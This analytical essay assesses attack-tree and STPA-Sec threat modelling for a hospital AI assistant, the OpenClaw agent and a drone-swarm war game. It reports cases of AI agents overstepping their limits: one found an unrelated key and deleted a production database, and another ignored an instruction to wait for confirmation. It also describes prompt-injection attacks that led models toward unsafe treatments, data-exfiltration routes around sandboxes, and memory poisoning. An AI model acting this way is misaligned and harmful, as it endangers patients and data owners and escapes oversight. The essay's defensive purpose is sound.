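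Protecting users' computers achieves little because an attacker can steal a login instead. Requiring human approval makes the attack harder to execute, but it doesn't improve the final score because the preconditions are already just as hard to meet. The researchers present this as a way to avoid duplicating protection, although they still recommend approval as a last resort.

Rating a path by its harder barrier assumes that everyone who passes that barrier also passes the easier one. The vaccine store's arithmetic suggests that if the two fail independently, the second barrier adds more protection than this rating reflects. A clinician who reviews a prescription is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a login system, so the scores probably undervalue human approval.

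The ranking also changes if the attacker poisons a knowledge base. None of the five preconditions applies to this attacker, so hardening all of them would leave the score at 7.5 under the same formula, while cleaning up and separating the text would reduce it to 5.9. A hospital that chose the set with the lowest score and cost level 2–3 would therefore get no protection from this attack.

Another rule in the formula can lower a system's score without the system becoming any safer. The rule treats the execution as complex unless most of the preconditions are simple. In the paper's small example, the attacker has one simple way in and one complex one, and the path's exploitability is 2.1. Without the complex way in, the formula gives 2.8. An extra option can't hurt an attacker, but analysts could make the system look safer by listing additional complex attacks.

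### Attacks on real models

Nagaraja and Bahsi didn't attack a running system, and in their first paper they left validation by clinicians and security specialists for later. Their scores can show which layer of an attack path limits the attacker under stated assumptions, and when adding another defense would no longer lower the score. The scores can't show how often an attack works or whether a particular hospital's system has that path.

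In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested the most feasible path in simulations. They added text to patients' messages that pushed commercial models toward unsafe treatments, sometimes with invented research as support. Three small models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without the added text. The unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 after the patient asked about safety.

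The same researchers tried to get larger models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. The test was small and used models from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models. The experiments also covered only the execution layer. The researchers altered the messages directly, while a real attacker would first have to get malicious code into the patient's browser or meet some other precondition.

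In *MPIB*, the severity of the harm depended on the route of the attack. Lee, Jang and Choi attacked 13 open models and graded the clinical harm of their answers from 0 to 4. Depending on the model, answers were severely harmful in 64.2% to 98.5% of cases when the attack was in the user's message, and in 1.6% to 64.1% when it was in a retrieved document. Qwen-2.5-32B gave at least moderately harmful answers in 59.4% of the document cases but severely harmful ones in only 1.6%. The hospital trees attach impact only to the root, so they would give both routes the same impact.

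The exact percentages deserve little weight because a language model graded the answers, and the researchers counted its unusable grades, more than a quarter of the total, as harmful. Still, an attack success rate that includes moderate harm can be a poor measure of how many patients would face serious danger.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested systems in which several AI agents discuss a case before deciding. A single injected passage changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice in up to 61% of cases. With Llama 3.3, the attack worked more often against a team of agents (60.9%) than against one model alone (52.2%). All the agents read the same patient record, so the injected text could push most of them to the same wrong answer.

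Sakib and colleagues also tested markers that separate outside text from instructions. Nagaraja and Bahsi include a similar measure in their cheapest set of defenses and assume it makes the attack harder. In Sakib and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded slightly more often with the markers in four of five systems. The increases were less than two percentage points and may be due to chance, but they don't support the lower score in the tree.

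### Known attacks in a clinical setting

Nagaraja and Bahsi built the trees entirely from threats and defenses they had already listed, and they chose the roots beforehand, so the trees contain no new types of attack and reveal no new hazards. Anything new has to come from how the steps combine.

Most of the attack paths would be familiar to someone testing a bank's assistant. They include stealing a login to inject text, taking over another user's session, corrupting training data and flooding the system with requests. The path to an unauthorized procedure combines misleading text with an orchestrator that doesn't check whether anyone has approved the action. This combination is worth testing, but an agent that makes payments could have the same weakness. Without the hospital's earlier analysis, we can't tell whether its engineers had foreseen the combination.

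A few paths depend more on medicine. In one of Nagaraja and Bahsi's examples, an insider changes the orchestrator's settings so that it skips allergy screening before treatment. The remaining steps can all be normal. The danger comes from the skipped step, which would count as an unsafe control action in STPA. Finding this path requires knowing the order in which clinicians work. Mixing patients' information depends less on medicine, because the underlying flaw is poor separation between sessions and only the harm is clinical.

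The best candidate for a new route comes from experiments by Sakib and colleagues, who added a note to a patient's record that attributed the wrong answer to a consensus of specialists. In their example, the patient is a newborn exposed to HIV, and the note changes the system's recommendation from preventive medicine to reassurance. The note contains no instructions, so a defense that looks for hidden instructions won't detect it. Even against the best existing defense for this attack, the attack succeeded in 31% of cases with one model and 44% with another.

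In Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack tree, the branch for text hidden in outside material requires a concealed instruction, so the false note, which lacks one, would be a new route. This classification is borderline because their 2025 threat model already mentions attackers who alter stored patient data and cause misdiagnoses. In a tree with a broad branch for "false information in the record", the note would be a new instance of an existing route.

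Sakib and colleagues also based a defense on doctors' notes, which commonly separate what staff observed or measured from what they concluded. A model makes the same separation, checks each conclusion against the observations, and removes unsupported conclusions. On medical exam questions, this reduced the attack success rate to between 3.7% and 7.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy when there was no attack.

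A red team could turn the false note into a test goal. An outsider who can add one document to the hospital's knowledge base tries to get the assistant to recommend a drug that a fictional patient is allergic to, and the attack succeeds only if the clinician on duty approves the prescription. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's branch, unsafe guidance from the assistant completes the attack, and the clinician appears only as a possible defense. But wrong advice on a screen is only a hazard, and including the clinician in the test would also show how often clinicians catch the error.

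## A personal AI agent: scoring attack trees before and after a fix

The hospital assistant existed only as a design, and its scores barely differed between branches. *MATRA*, whose trees start from an "impact scenario", analyzes OpenClaw, a program that anyone can install, and scores the same tree before and after a fix.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant created by the developer Peter Steinberger. It connects a language model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and lets the model run commands, manage email and browse the web from the user's computer (TechTarget, *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*).

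The researchers imagine a solo developer who sells an online booking platform to other businesses. The developer gives the agent instructions over Telegram, and the agent reads and answers customers' support emails through a plugin written by the OpenClaw community. The agent can query the live database, which the website, payment system and sales reports share. Its working folder contains the platform's source code and a file of database passwords and access keys. By default, OpenClaw has no sandbox, so the agent's commands run directly on the developer's computer.

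### From assets to trees

MATRA has four stages: mapping the system, rating impacts, building trees and scoring them. The map is a diagram of how data moves between the agent, its tools and outside parties, with a boundary wherever data passes into a more trusted part of the system. The researchers use it to list seven assets: credentials, messaging accounts, working files, the agent's memory, the agent itself, the database and the platform's users. Users are included because an attacker could make the agent send them fraudulent messages in the developer's name.

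In the second stage, the analyst chooses the threats that have a motive and a way in, which here are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. The system's owner then rates how badly the business would suffer (low, moderate or high) if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. These ratings produce nine impact scenarios, all with a high impact except the poisoning of the agent's memory.

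Each scenario becomes the root of a tree. In the scenario "customers' personal data and booking records leak", the attacker must both manipulate the agent and get the data out, so an AND node joins these two objectives. Each objective branches into general techniques, and each technique branches into vectors, the places where it could happen in this particular system. For example, prompt injection is a technique, and an attachment to a support email is a vector for it. The analyst takes the techniques from published catalogs, including those of OWASP and MITRE, and uses the map to find the vectors.

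### The scoring rule

The analyst rates each vector twice. One rating compares the attacker's capability with the skill the vector requires. The other estimates how likely the vector is to work despite the controls already in place. A grid combines the two ratings:

| Ratings | Likelihood of the vector |
|---|---|
| Two highs, or a high and a moderate | High |
| A high and a low, or two moderates | Moderate |
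| A moderate and a low, or two lows | Low |

Within each objective, only the likeliest vector counts, because an attacker will take the easiest path. Across objectives, the lowest result counts, because all of them have to succeed. If low, moderate and high are 1, 2 and 3, the rule for two objectives is:

risk = impact × min(likeliest vector of objective 1, likeliest vector of objective 2)

A high-impact scenario can therefore score only 9 (very high), 6 (high) or 3 (moderate), so controls that only reduce likelihood cannot bring it below 3.

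MATRA's ratings are not probabilities, so they can't be multiplied at an AND node as the chances in the vaccine store's tree were. Taking the minimum across objectives tends to overstate the risk, as in the hospital trees, while counting only the most likely vector tends to understate it, as in the vaccine store. The researchers acknowledge the understatement, which matters when an attacker has many moderately good options, and recommend also looking at the full attack surface, meaning every feasible vector.

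The scores are a poor measure of the size of an improvement. A fall from 9 to 3, for example, doesn't mean that the danger has fallen by two-thirds. MATRA follows the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) from NIST, the US standards institute, which explains that numbers on this kind of scale lose their meaning in other contexts.

### The leak of customer data

In this scenario, a malicious customer with little technical skill emails support an attachment that contains hidden instructions. While handling that one message, the agent reads the instructions, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. The researchers score the scenario under three configurations.

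| Configuration | Manipulate the agent | Get the data out | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, email allow-list and output filter | High | Low | High | 3 |

The sandbox stops the agent from sending the data out with a shell command. Two other paths stay open because they operate outside the sandbox. The agent can email the records, or it can put them into the web address of an image in its Telegram reply, which the developer's app then loads automatically. The attack surface is smaller, but the score doesn't change because one open path is enough for the attack to succeed. To close the remaining paths, the allow-list limits whom the agent can email, and the filter removes or rewrites web addresses that contain encoded data.

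The first objective's score stays high throughout, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails. The researchers conclude that the best controls limit what a manipulated agent can do. This is reasonable, but the final score of 3 looks optimistic for three reasons.

First, the attacker is a customer, and the agent is supposed to answer customers, so an allow-list would probably include the attacker's address. Second, the researchers note elsewhere that the agent's browser also runs outside the sandbox. Neither the allow-list nor a filter on replies controls which pages the browser opens, and a page request can also carry data out. Third, the scoring grid gives a moderate likelihood to a vector that is easy for the attacker but mostly blocked. The leak's score therefore falls to 3 only if every way of getting the data out requires at least moderate skill from this low-skill customer.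 If one of them were easy, the score would be 6.

### Corrupted bookings without an attacker

MATRA applies the same kind of tree to accidents. The root is corrupted booking or invoice records, and the first objective is unexpected model behavior instead of manipulation of the agent. In its example, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid" and cancels every old booking. Customers get false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund completed payments.

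The researchers rate such a mistake as moderately likely. Once the agent makes it, nothing stops the command, so the likelihood of the second objective is high. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, moderate, and with a high impact the risk is 6. If the agent can only read the database, the likelihood of the second objective falls to low and the risk to 3. Without the fix, an attack in which a customer injects the same command would score 9, because the likelihood of manipulating the agent is rated high.

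The impact rating is debatable. The paper's table lists accidental corruption of the database as moderate impact and deliberate corruption as high, and MATRA gives each scenario the highest rating from any source. With the moderate rating, the score would fall from 4 to 2 instead of 6 to 3.

The read-only role also has a practical drawback, since the agent can no longer cancel bookings. As an alternative, the researchers suggest holding each change until a person confirms it, which would let the agent keep that ability, but they don't score this option. The software has to enforce the pause, because an agent may ignore an instruction to wait. TechTarget reports that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to wait for her confirmation, but it deleted hundreds of her emails anyway.

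A real accident shows another weakness in the fix. *Gone in 9 seconds*, an article from the Australian Computer Society, describes how an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials didn't work. It found an unrelated access key and used it to delete the storage volume, which also held the recent backups. The newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old.

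A read-only database role wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent bypassed the database and deleted the storage underneath. The imaginary developer's agent could do something similar, since its working folder contains other passwords and keys. The fix in the tree works only if the agent can't reach those passwords and keys.

### Test goals from the surviving branches

The scored tree gives a red team a short list of things to check. Testing whether an email can manipulate the agent adds little, because the researchers already assume that it can. The more useful tests turn on all the recommended controls and look for a way around them. For the booking platform, with invented customers in a copy of the database, three goals might be:

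| | Support reply | Browser | Blocked change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A customer | A customer | None |
| Access | Can email support from an address on the allow-list | Can email support | The developer makes ordinary requests |
| Target state | Another customer's record arrives in the attacker's inbox | Another customer's record reaches a web server that the testers control | A booking changes although the agent's database role is read-only |

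Testers need no hostile input for the third goal. They ask for routine changes that the agent's own role doesn't allow, and check whether it looks for another password, as the PocketOS agent did. They should repeat the requests many times, since a harmful mistake may be rare.

Success in any of these tests would reveal a new route to a harm already on the list. The original email attack is at most a new instance of a known pattern, because the researchers took the pattern from an earlier demonstration. A solo developer, though, is unlikely to have written a hazard list before the analysis, so they may find much of the tree new even if every technique in it came from a catalog.

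### Expert ratings and measured attack rates

The likelihoods in MATRA are expert judgments, not measured attack rates. The researchers use coarse ratings, record the reason for each, and suggest that data from red-team benchmarks could improve the ratings. Two benchmarks of OpenClaw show that this would be hard.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) attacked a working copy of OpenClaw with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. It tried 169 attacks on each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 120 scenarios in isolated test environments and found success rates of 40% to 75%. The two studies' success rates differ even more for email, the attack channel in the leak scenario.

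| Model | Email attacks in *LivePI* | Email attacks in *ClawSafety* |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 60% |
| Most resistant model | 2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 45% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Least resistant model | 20% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 75% (GPT-5.1) |

Kimi K2.5 was ten times as vulnerable in one benchmark as in the other. Zhao and colleagues used ten fixed templates for their emails. Wei and colleagues refined their emails until they read like ordinary requests from coworkers, and the agent saw them only after more than 40 turns of normal work. Wei and colleagues' figures are probably closer to what a patient attacker could achieve.

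The choice of benchmark could determine whether the developer fixes anything. If an analyst treated 2% as a low likelihood, the minimum rule would give the data leak a score of 3 even without controls. But a customer can send more than one email, and thirty independent emails with a 2% chance each would have a 45% chance of at least one success. The researchers' rating of high therefore seems defensible even for the most resistant model.

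The choice of channel can matter more than the choice of model. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks in group chats succeeded every time against all five models. OpenClaw passed messages from anyone in the group to the model as if they came from the user. An analyst could find this flaw in the software around the model by following the data across the trust boundaries on MATRA's map.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a fix, which combined a filter for incoming text with rules that allowed each action the agent proposed, blocked it or sent it for human review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. In ordinary work, the rules interrupted 9 of 899 actions. This supports MATRA's advice to limit what the agent can do, although the researchers wrote the rules for these particular attacks and warn that the result is not a general guarantee.

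### What the catalogs leave out

The researchers state that a MATRA tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogs behind it. These catalogs change quickly. MITRE's *ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) examined four cases reported between January 25 and February 3 and found seven new techniques. A tree filled in from the catalog in mid-January would not have included them.

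The researchers argue that a tree at least makes such gaps easy to locate. When someone publishes a new technique, the analyst can see which objective it serves and which scenarios share that objective. The scoring rule also shows how much the gap matters. A new way to manipulate the agent leaves the leak's score unchanged because that objective already scores high, but a new way to get data out could raise the repaired score from 3 back to 9.

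Some gaps are in the tree's structure rather than its leaves. In one of MITRE's cases, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, with the owners' credentials readable in a configuration file. An attacker who copies those credentials doesn't need to manipulate the agent, yet MATRA makes manipulating it the first objective of every deliberate leak. According to TechTarget, the security company Bitsight counted 679 publicly reachable copies of OpenClaw on January 27, 2026, and 31,674 on February 8.

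Another of MITRE's cases was a demonstration with a poisoned skill, an add-on that users download to extend the agent. The developer's email plugin also comes from the community, but the researchers' four threats don't include a dishonest plugin author. This omission was made in the second stage, and the technique catalogs can't fix it.

Catalogs can also add branches that aren't worth testing. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) cautions that a documented threat may never have worked against an actual agent. Its review kept only 22 studies that tried at least one concrete attack on an agent and published enough material for others to check.

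Memory poisoning may deserve more attention than its moderate impact suggests. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), automated attacks planted lasting instructions in OpenClaw's memory file in 53% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. According to MITRE, OpenClaw stored web page text and user commands in the same way, with no record of which to trust. Like the false maintenance notice in the vaccine store, a planted instruction could take effect weeks later, and it could do so in any of the eight high-impact scenarios. Analysts should therefore include memory poisoning as a branch in those scenarios' trees, as well as giving it a tree of its own.

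### Business impact or functional failure at the root

In MATRA, the analyst starts by asking how a compromised asset would hurt the business, while a functional hazard analysis (FHA) starts from the system's functions. According to NIST's guide, the starting point of a risk assessment can bias its results and hide some risks.

Starting from assets identifies harms that an FHA tends to miss, such as the leaked patient records and fraudulent invoices in the vaccine store. MATRA includes the customers and their data in its list of assets from the beginning.

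Harm by omission is easier to find by starting from the agent's functions. Suppose a customer reports that two families have booked the same cottage, and the agent marks the email as answered without telling anyone. No data leaks or changes, and the system stays available. An FHA of the function "pass on urgent complaints" would include this failure, and so would STPA. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to an AI model that writes code and runs commands. Its unsafe control actions include the model failing to run a command that the task requires and an engineer stopping the model too late. Yue had the second problem when she couldn't stop her agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

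The two methods also differ in whose harm they count. MATRA grades impact by disruption, financial loss and damage to reputation, as the owner sees them. Leaking one customer's home address to a violent former partner might do the business very little harm. The aviation severity scale counts injury to people directly, but it would cover this case only if the analysts had included a row for the leak. MATRA notes that its assessment doesn't include a dedicated privacy analysis, which could help here.

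Both starting points can miss accidents like the Mars lander's, in which every part works. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that AI systems can have such accidents too. For example, the developer might ask the agent to cancel every booking that the database lists as unpaid, and the agent might do so while the payment system is still processing that morning's payments. MATRA's root for corrupted records covers this outcome, but the tree below it begins with unexpected behavior by the model, and here the model did what the developer asked.

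## A drone-swarm war game: which attacks the defenders had foreseen

STPA can describe accidents in which every part works, like the wrongly cancelled bookings, and STPA-Sec extends it to attacks. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a war game in which two teams applied STPA-Sec to the same swarm of surveillance drones. The exercise responded to complaints about AI red teaming from Sinha and colleagues, who, like the researchers, work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). The defenders used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose protections, and the attackers used it to plan attacks. Because each team wrote its own analysis, the researchers could count how many attacks the defenders had foreseen, a figure missing from all the earlier cases. The defenders had foreseen 10 of the attackers'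 21 attacks.

### How STPA-Sec works

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed starting a security analysis with the features of a system that let it get into a vulnerable state, which a threat then exploits, rather than with the threats themselves, as conventional analyses often do. STPA-Sec therefore keeps the first three steps of STPA, up to the list of unsafe control actions. In the fourth step, analysts look for attacks as well as accidents that would cause those actions.

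In the war game, the drones patrol the perimeter of a military base under a single human operator. The operator tells an AI agent what to do, and the agent sends mission commands through a tool server to the flight control system, which steers the drones. A computer vision model examines the sensor data and passes its detections to the tool server. Status reports and alerts go back to the operator.

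One line of the analysis concerns the loss of the base's defense. A hazard that could lead to this loss is the system failing to detect an intruder, and one unsafe control action that leads to the hazard is a drone issuing no alert when an unidentified person is present. The analysts then ask how an attacker could prevent the alert. Strictly speaking, an alert is feedback to the operator, so another analyst might write the unsafe control action as the operator not sending guards, with the missing alert as its cause, but the attacks would be the same.

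Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one repair may prevent both. Suppose a drone leaves its route to look at a flapping sheet of plastic while an intruder crosses the fence. Limiting how long a drone may stay away would help whether the wind or an accomplice moved the plastic. The argument is weaker for identifying people, because a badge that stops guards from mistaking colleagues for strangers may be useless against someone who forges badges.

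The attackers had to change the method because they didn't know how the defenders had built the system.

| Step | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose | List the losses and hazards to prevent | Choose the losses and hazards to cause |
| Model the control structure | Draw the system's actual commands and feedback | Work out what any such system must do to prevent the losses |
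| Find unsafe control actions | Use the full diagram | Use incomplete knowledge |
| Find attacks | Prefer protections that work against many attacks | Prefer attacks that work however the system is built, and plan the reconnaissance they need |

### Working out the system from outside

For the second step, the attackers borrowed a method meant for designers. Poh (2025), in *A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures*, starts with an early STPA of a system and derives the behavior that a safe version would need. His example is air traffic management for small aircraft carrying passengers or cargo within a city:

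1. In one STPA scenario, the traffic managers learn of a possible collision but are too busy with other conflicts to deal with it.
2. This gives a requirement that the system must coordinate aircraft to resolve every conflict it identifies.
3. Something in the system must therefore have the responsibility of preventing conflicts.
4. Whatever has that responsibility must be able to change the aircraft's planned paths. It also needs their acknowledgements and an up-to-date picture of the airspace.
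5. That picture requires a further responsibility, which is to collect every aircraft's position and planned path.

The result is a conceptual architecture, which diagrams responsibilities, commands and feedback without specifying which component does what. Designers can use it to compare ways of assigning the responsibilities, and attackers can use it to look for commands that could go wrong and feedback that someone could falsify.

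The attackers attributed five responsibilities to the drone system. It had to plan the mission, avoid obstacles and other aircraft, turn the plan into actions, keep each drone stable and on its route, and recognize and remember anything worth reporting. The defenders' system had all five. Walsh and colleagues conclude that a red team can identify a system's essential responsibilities, and the related unsafe control actions, without seeing inside it.

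Five broad responsibilities are a modest test of this, though, because almost any patrol drone would have them. The method also derives only what a system must do, so it can't reveal what else the system can do. An outsider analyzing the vaccine store this way would have no reason to suspect that its agent can open clinics' appointment lists.

Poh offers some evidence that the method finds things other analysts overlook. He compared centralized and decentralized ways of preventing collisions and found 19 benefits and drawbacks, while two earlier papers had yielded nine. Five of his 19 concerned feedback and external inputs, a category those papers hadn't covered. But he made the count himself, compared his results with only two papers, and was studying design choices rather than attacks.

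### Agreement on losses and hazards

Both teams listed the same four losses, but in a different order. The defenders put death or injury first, followed by equipment damage, mission failure and loss of sensitive information. The attackers put loss of sensitive information first, followed by mission failure, death or injury, and equipment damage. If the order reflects priorities, a red team working down the defenders' list would reach the attackers' top priority last. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking STPA results by the losses they lead to, which makes sense for deciding what to repair but may be a poor guide to what an attacker will try.

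The hazard lists also matched closely. The defenders listed seven hazards and the attackers six, because the defenders split two of the attackers' hazards into separate entries.

| Defenders' hazards | Attackers' hazards |
|---|---|
| A drone flies too close to other objects in the air | A drone is too close to other aircraft |
| A drone flies too close to terrain | A drone is too close to the ground or to objects |
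| The system detects hostile activity that isn't there; the system misses hostile activity | A drone can't accurately collect and report mission data |
| The system sends information over an insecure channel; the system releases information to someone unauthorized | A drone can't protect mission data |
| An adversary captures a drone | A malicious person gets physical access to a drone |
| No equivalent | A drone becomes uncontrollable |

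Walsh and colleagues explain the match by pointing out that hazards don't depend on how engineers build a system. This is probably part of the reason, but the teams may also have learned from the same examples. Leveson and Thomas's handbook lists example losses that include death or injury, vehicle damage, failure of a surveillance or defense mission, and loss of sensitive information. Its example hazards include aircraft that come too close to each other, a vehicle that comes too close to terrain, and an unmanned aircraft that doesn't complete its surveillance mission.

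Two teams that use the same textbook can miss the same hazards, so their agreement is weak evidence that the list is complete. For example, neither team listed a hazard for drones that film the base's neighbors, although STPA can cover privacy if the analysts choose to include it.

The defenders listed collisions but missed loss of control, even though Leveson and Thomas give an "uncontrolled" aircraft and one too close to other aircraft as examples of unsafe states in the same sentence. Loss of control can cause collisions, but it is also a separate hazard, because an uncontrollable drone might drift away from the base without hitting anything and leave part of the fence unwatched.

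The omission affects the design because STPA turns each hazard into constraints. If the defenders had listed this hazard, they would have derived the constraint that every drone must stay controllable. They could also have required the system to detect when a drone stops responding and to limit the damage, perhaps by making it land. Protections against other hazards might do this too, but without this hazard on the list, nobody has to check that they do.

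### Three attacks on the alerts

Walsh and colleagues work through three attacks meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present.

| Attack | Why it might work | Defenders' protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise the intruders as the base's own troops | The system must not issue alerts for friendly forces | AprilTags, printed markers that identify friendly forces to a camera | Fails |
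| Put adversarial patches on the intruders | These patterns cause errors in vision models and can hide a person from them | Considered training the model against patches and processing images to weaken their effect | Needs practical testing |
| Create ambiguous signs of activity elsewhere | Drones automatically leave their routes to investigate such signs | None | Succeeds |

The disguise fails because the defenders don't rely on uniforms. This holds only if the tags are hard to copy, and anyone who gets close enough can photograph the printed pattern. The researchers don't describe any safeguard against copies, or a second round in which the attackers could respond to the tags. A real attacker would probably watch the base first, and the attackers' version of STPA-Sec includes planning such reconnaissance. The result therefore shows only that the disguise fails as a first attempt.

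Discussion can't settle whether a patch would hide someone, because that depends on the vision model, the distance, the light and the camera angle. The defenders' measures might also reduce the effect without removing it. Here the war game is useful mainly for deciding what to test. The researchers list identifying which protections need more research or formal testing as one of the exercise's benefits.

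The diversion could work even if every component functioned correctly and the vision model were perfectly accurate, because the signs really are ambiguous and a surveillance drone ought to look at them. The danger arises when an attacker knows about this sensible rule and exploits it. The Mars lander's software was similarly following its rule about signals from the legs. Jailbreak testers who only typed prompts into the agent would have no reason to look for the diversion.

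A red team could turn the diversion into a test goal for a closed training site. The attacker would be an outsider with no access to the base or its computers. In the target state, a tester crosses the fence and the operator gets no alert for five minutes, while a separate camera on the fence records the crossing. Repeating the trial would show how often the diversion works and how long the gap lasts, which a discussion can't. If the defenders responded by sending a second drone to cover the first one's route, the testers should also try the listed attack that triggers investigations by two drones at once.

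### The 21 attacks

Walsh and colleagues judged 20 of the 21 attacks relevant to the defenders' system. The defenders had foreseen 10 attacks and missed 11. Ten of the 21 attacks succeeded at least in part.

The researchers' list of the 21 attacks has only 20 entries. The simplest explanation is that they left out the one they judged irrelevant, but they don't confirm it. The 20 can be sorted roughly by the part of the system they act on:

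| Target | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Positioning, sensors and radio (7) | Block satellite positioning so that a drone crosses its permitted boundary; shift its position to damage the base's reputation; leave it unable to navigate; fool its laser distance sensor with mirrors; set off its fail-safes through sensor failures; attack while the sensors work poorly; jam its radio |
| Flight and power (3) | Cause a collision with very thin wires; drain the battery; cause a collision with a building in bad weather |
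| Investigation rules and the operator (3) | Divert a drone with ambiguous signs; divert two at once; overwhelm the operator with alerts |
| Recognition of people and objects (4) | Disguise intruders; use adversarial patches; use images to cause false alerts; defeat recognition that relies on a majority vote |
| Language model (2) | Place a prompt injection in the physical surroundings; corrupt the model's memory with false detections |
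| Computers and network (1) | Flood them to slow critical processes |

Only six of the 20 target the vision or language models. This fits the researchers' conclusion that STPA-Sec gives red teams a broader view of a system, including the dependencies between its parts, instead of focusing them on the generative AI model. By contrast, all the AI red-team papers that Sinha and colleagues reviewed involved attacks on an AI component.

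The exercise can't show that STPA-Sec caused the difference. No other team attacked the same system with an attack tree, a catalog or no method at all, and drones have sensors, batteries and radios that anyone familiar with them would think of attacking. A fairer trial would give several teams the same system and amount of time, and vary only the method.

Several of the attacks use a helpful feature against the system. An attacker who can trigger the fail-safes, which are meant to bring a faulty drone down safely, can remove a working drone from its patrol. Too many alerts can hide the one that matters from the operator. The vaccine store's tree missed a similar attack, in which false alarms led the staff to mute the alerts. Attacking the language model's memory with false detections may work the same way, by teaching the agent to ignore a real intruder.

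If the defenders added a rule that any unresponsive drone must land, they would reduce the danger from the missing hazard, an uncontrollable drone, but they would also give an attacker with a radio jammer an easy way to ground it. A red team should therefore test both whether such protections work in an accident and whether an attacker can trigger them.

### How much the counts can support

A sample of 21 attacks is small. If they were a random sample of the attacks such a team might devise, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 32% to 72% for the share that the defenders missed and from about 28% to 68% for the share that succeeded at least in part.

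Even these ranges are probably too narrow. One team invented all the attacks for one scenario, and some resemble each other, such as diverting one drone and diverting two. Both teams took part in a single exercise run by one institute. Defenders with years of experience in guarding bases might have foreseen more, and attackers with more time or inside knowledge might have found attacks harder to foresee.

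The outcomes also seem to be judgments rather than trial results. Walsh and colleagues call the setting a vignette and report no flights or simulations. They don't say who played each team or who decided whether an attack had worked. They rated attacks as successful, partially successful or unsuccessful, so they must have rated the patch attack before anyone tested it. If they counted it as a success and it failed in practice, the successes would fall from 10 to 9, or 43% of the attacks. If they counted it as a failure and it worked, the successes would rise to 11, or 52%. One uncertain attack makes little difference, but other outcomes could be just as uncertain.

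More importantly, the researchers don't report how many of the 10 successful attacks were among the 11 the defenders had failed to foresee. The number could be anything from 0 to 10. If it was 10, the defenders stopped every attack they foresaw, and they would need a better way to search for attacks. If it was 0, every unforeseen attack failed and the 10 successful ones had all been foreseen, so the defenders would need better protections.

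The diversion succeeded and the defenders had no protection against it, which suggests that at least one successful attack was unforeseen. They may have foreseen it and accepted the risk, but that seems less likely. Unforeseen attacks can also fail. Under STPA-Sec, defenders should prefer protections that work against many attacks, and such a protection, for example a second sensor of a different type, might stop an attack that nobody had thought of.

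The researchers also leave out how many attacks the defenders foresaw that the attackers missed. That number would help estimate how many attacks neither team found. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a pond. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With two teams, the estimate is:

total attacks ≈ (attackers' attacks × defenders' attacks) ÷ attacks on both lists

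The attackers listed 21 attacks, 10 of which were also on the defenders' list. If the defenders had foreseen 20 attacks in all, the estimated total would be 42. The two teams together would have found 31 of these, leaving about 11 that neither had found. If the defenders had foreseen 40, the estimated total would be 84, with about 33 found by neither team.

The formula assumes that the teams searched independently and that every attack was equally easy to think of. Two teams using the same method will probably think of the same attacks more often than the formula assumes, so the real number of missing attacks would be higher than the estimate. The base's commander would still learn more from a rough estimate than from the 52%, which covers only attacks that somebody found.

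The slides from the talk are the fullest report of the war game that a search found. A table listing each attack, its hazard, whether the defenders had foreseen the attack and whether it worked would answer most of these questions. So would the defenders' own list of attacks. SEI could publish both without running the exercise again.

### New routes and one new hazard

The attackers wrote their own hazard list, so the war game doesn't directly test goals taken from the defenders' list. The difference would have been small, though, because a red team that started from the defenders' seven hazards would have covered five of the attackers' six, and most of the listed attacks could help bring about those five.

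The unforeseen attacks are therefore mainly possible new routes to hazards the defenders already knew about. The clearest example is the diversion, in which an attacker draws the drone away. The defenders had listed "System does not detect adversarial activity" as a hazard and had protections against disguises and patches, but none against diversions. Testing whether the vision model recognizes intruders would not have revealed this gap.

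The number of new routes could be well below 11, because Walsh and colleagues don't say how closely an attack had to match one of the defenders' scenarios to count as foreseen. Defenders who had planned for false position signals in general might not have considered the slow drift on the attackers' list. That attack could then count as unforeseen even though it is only a new instance of a known route.

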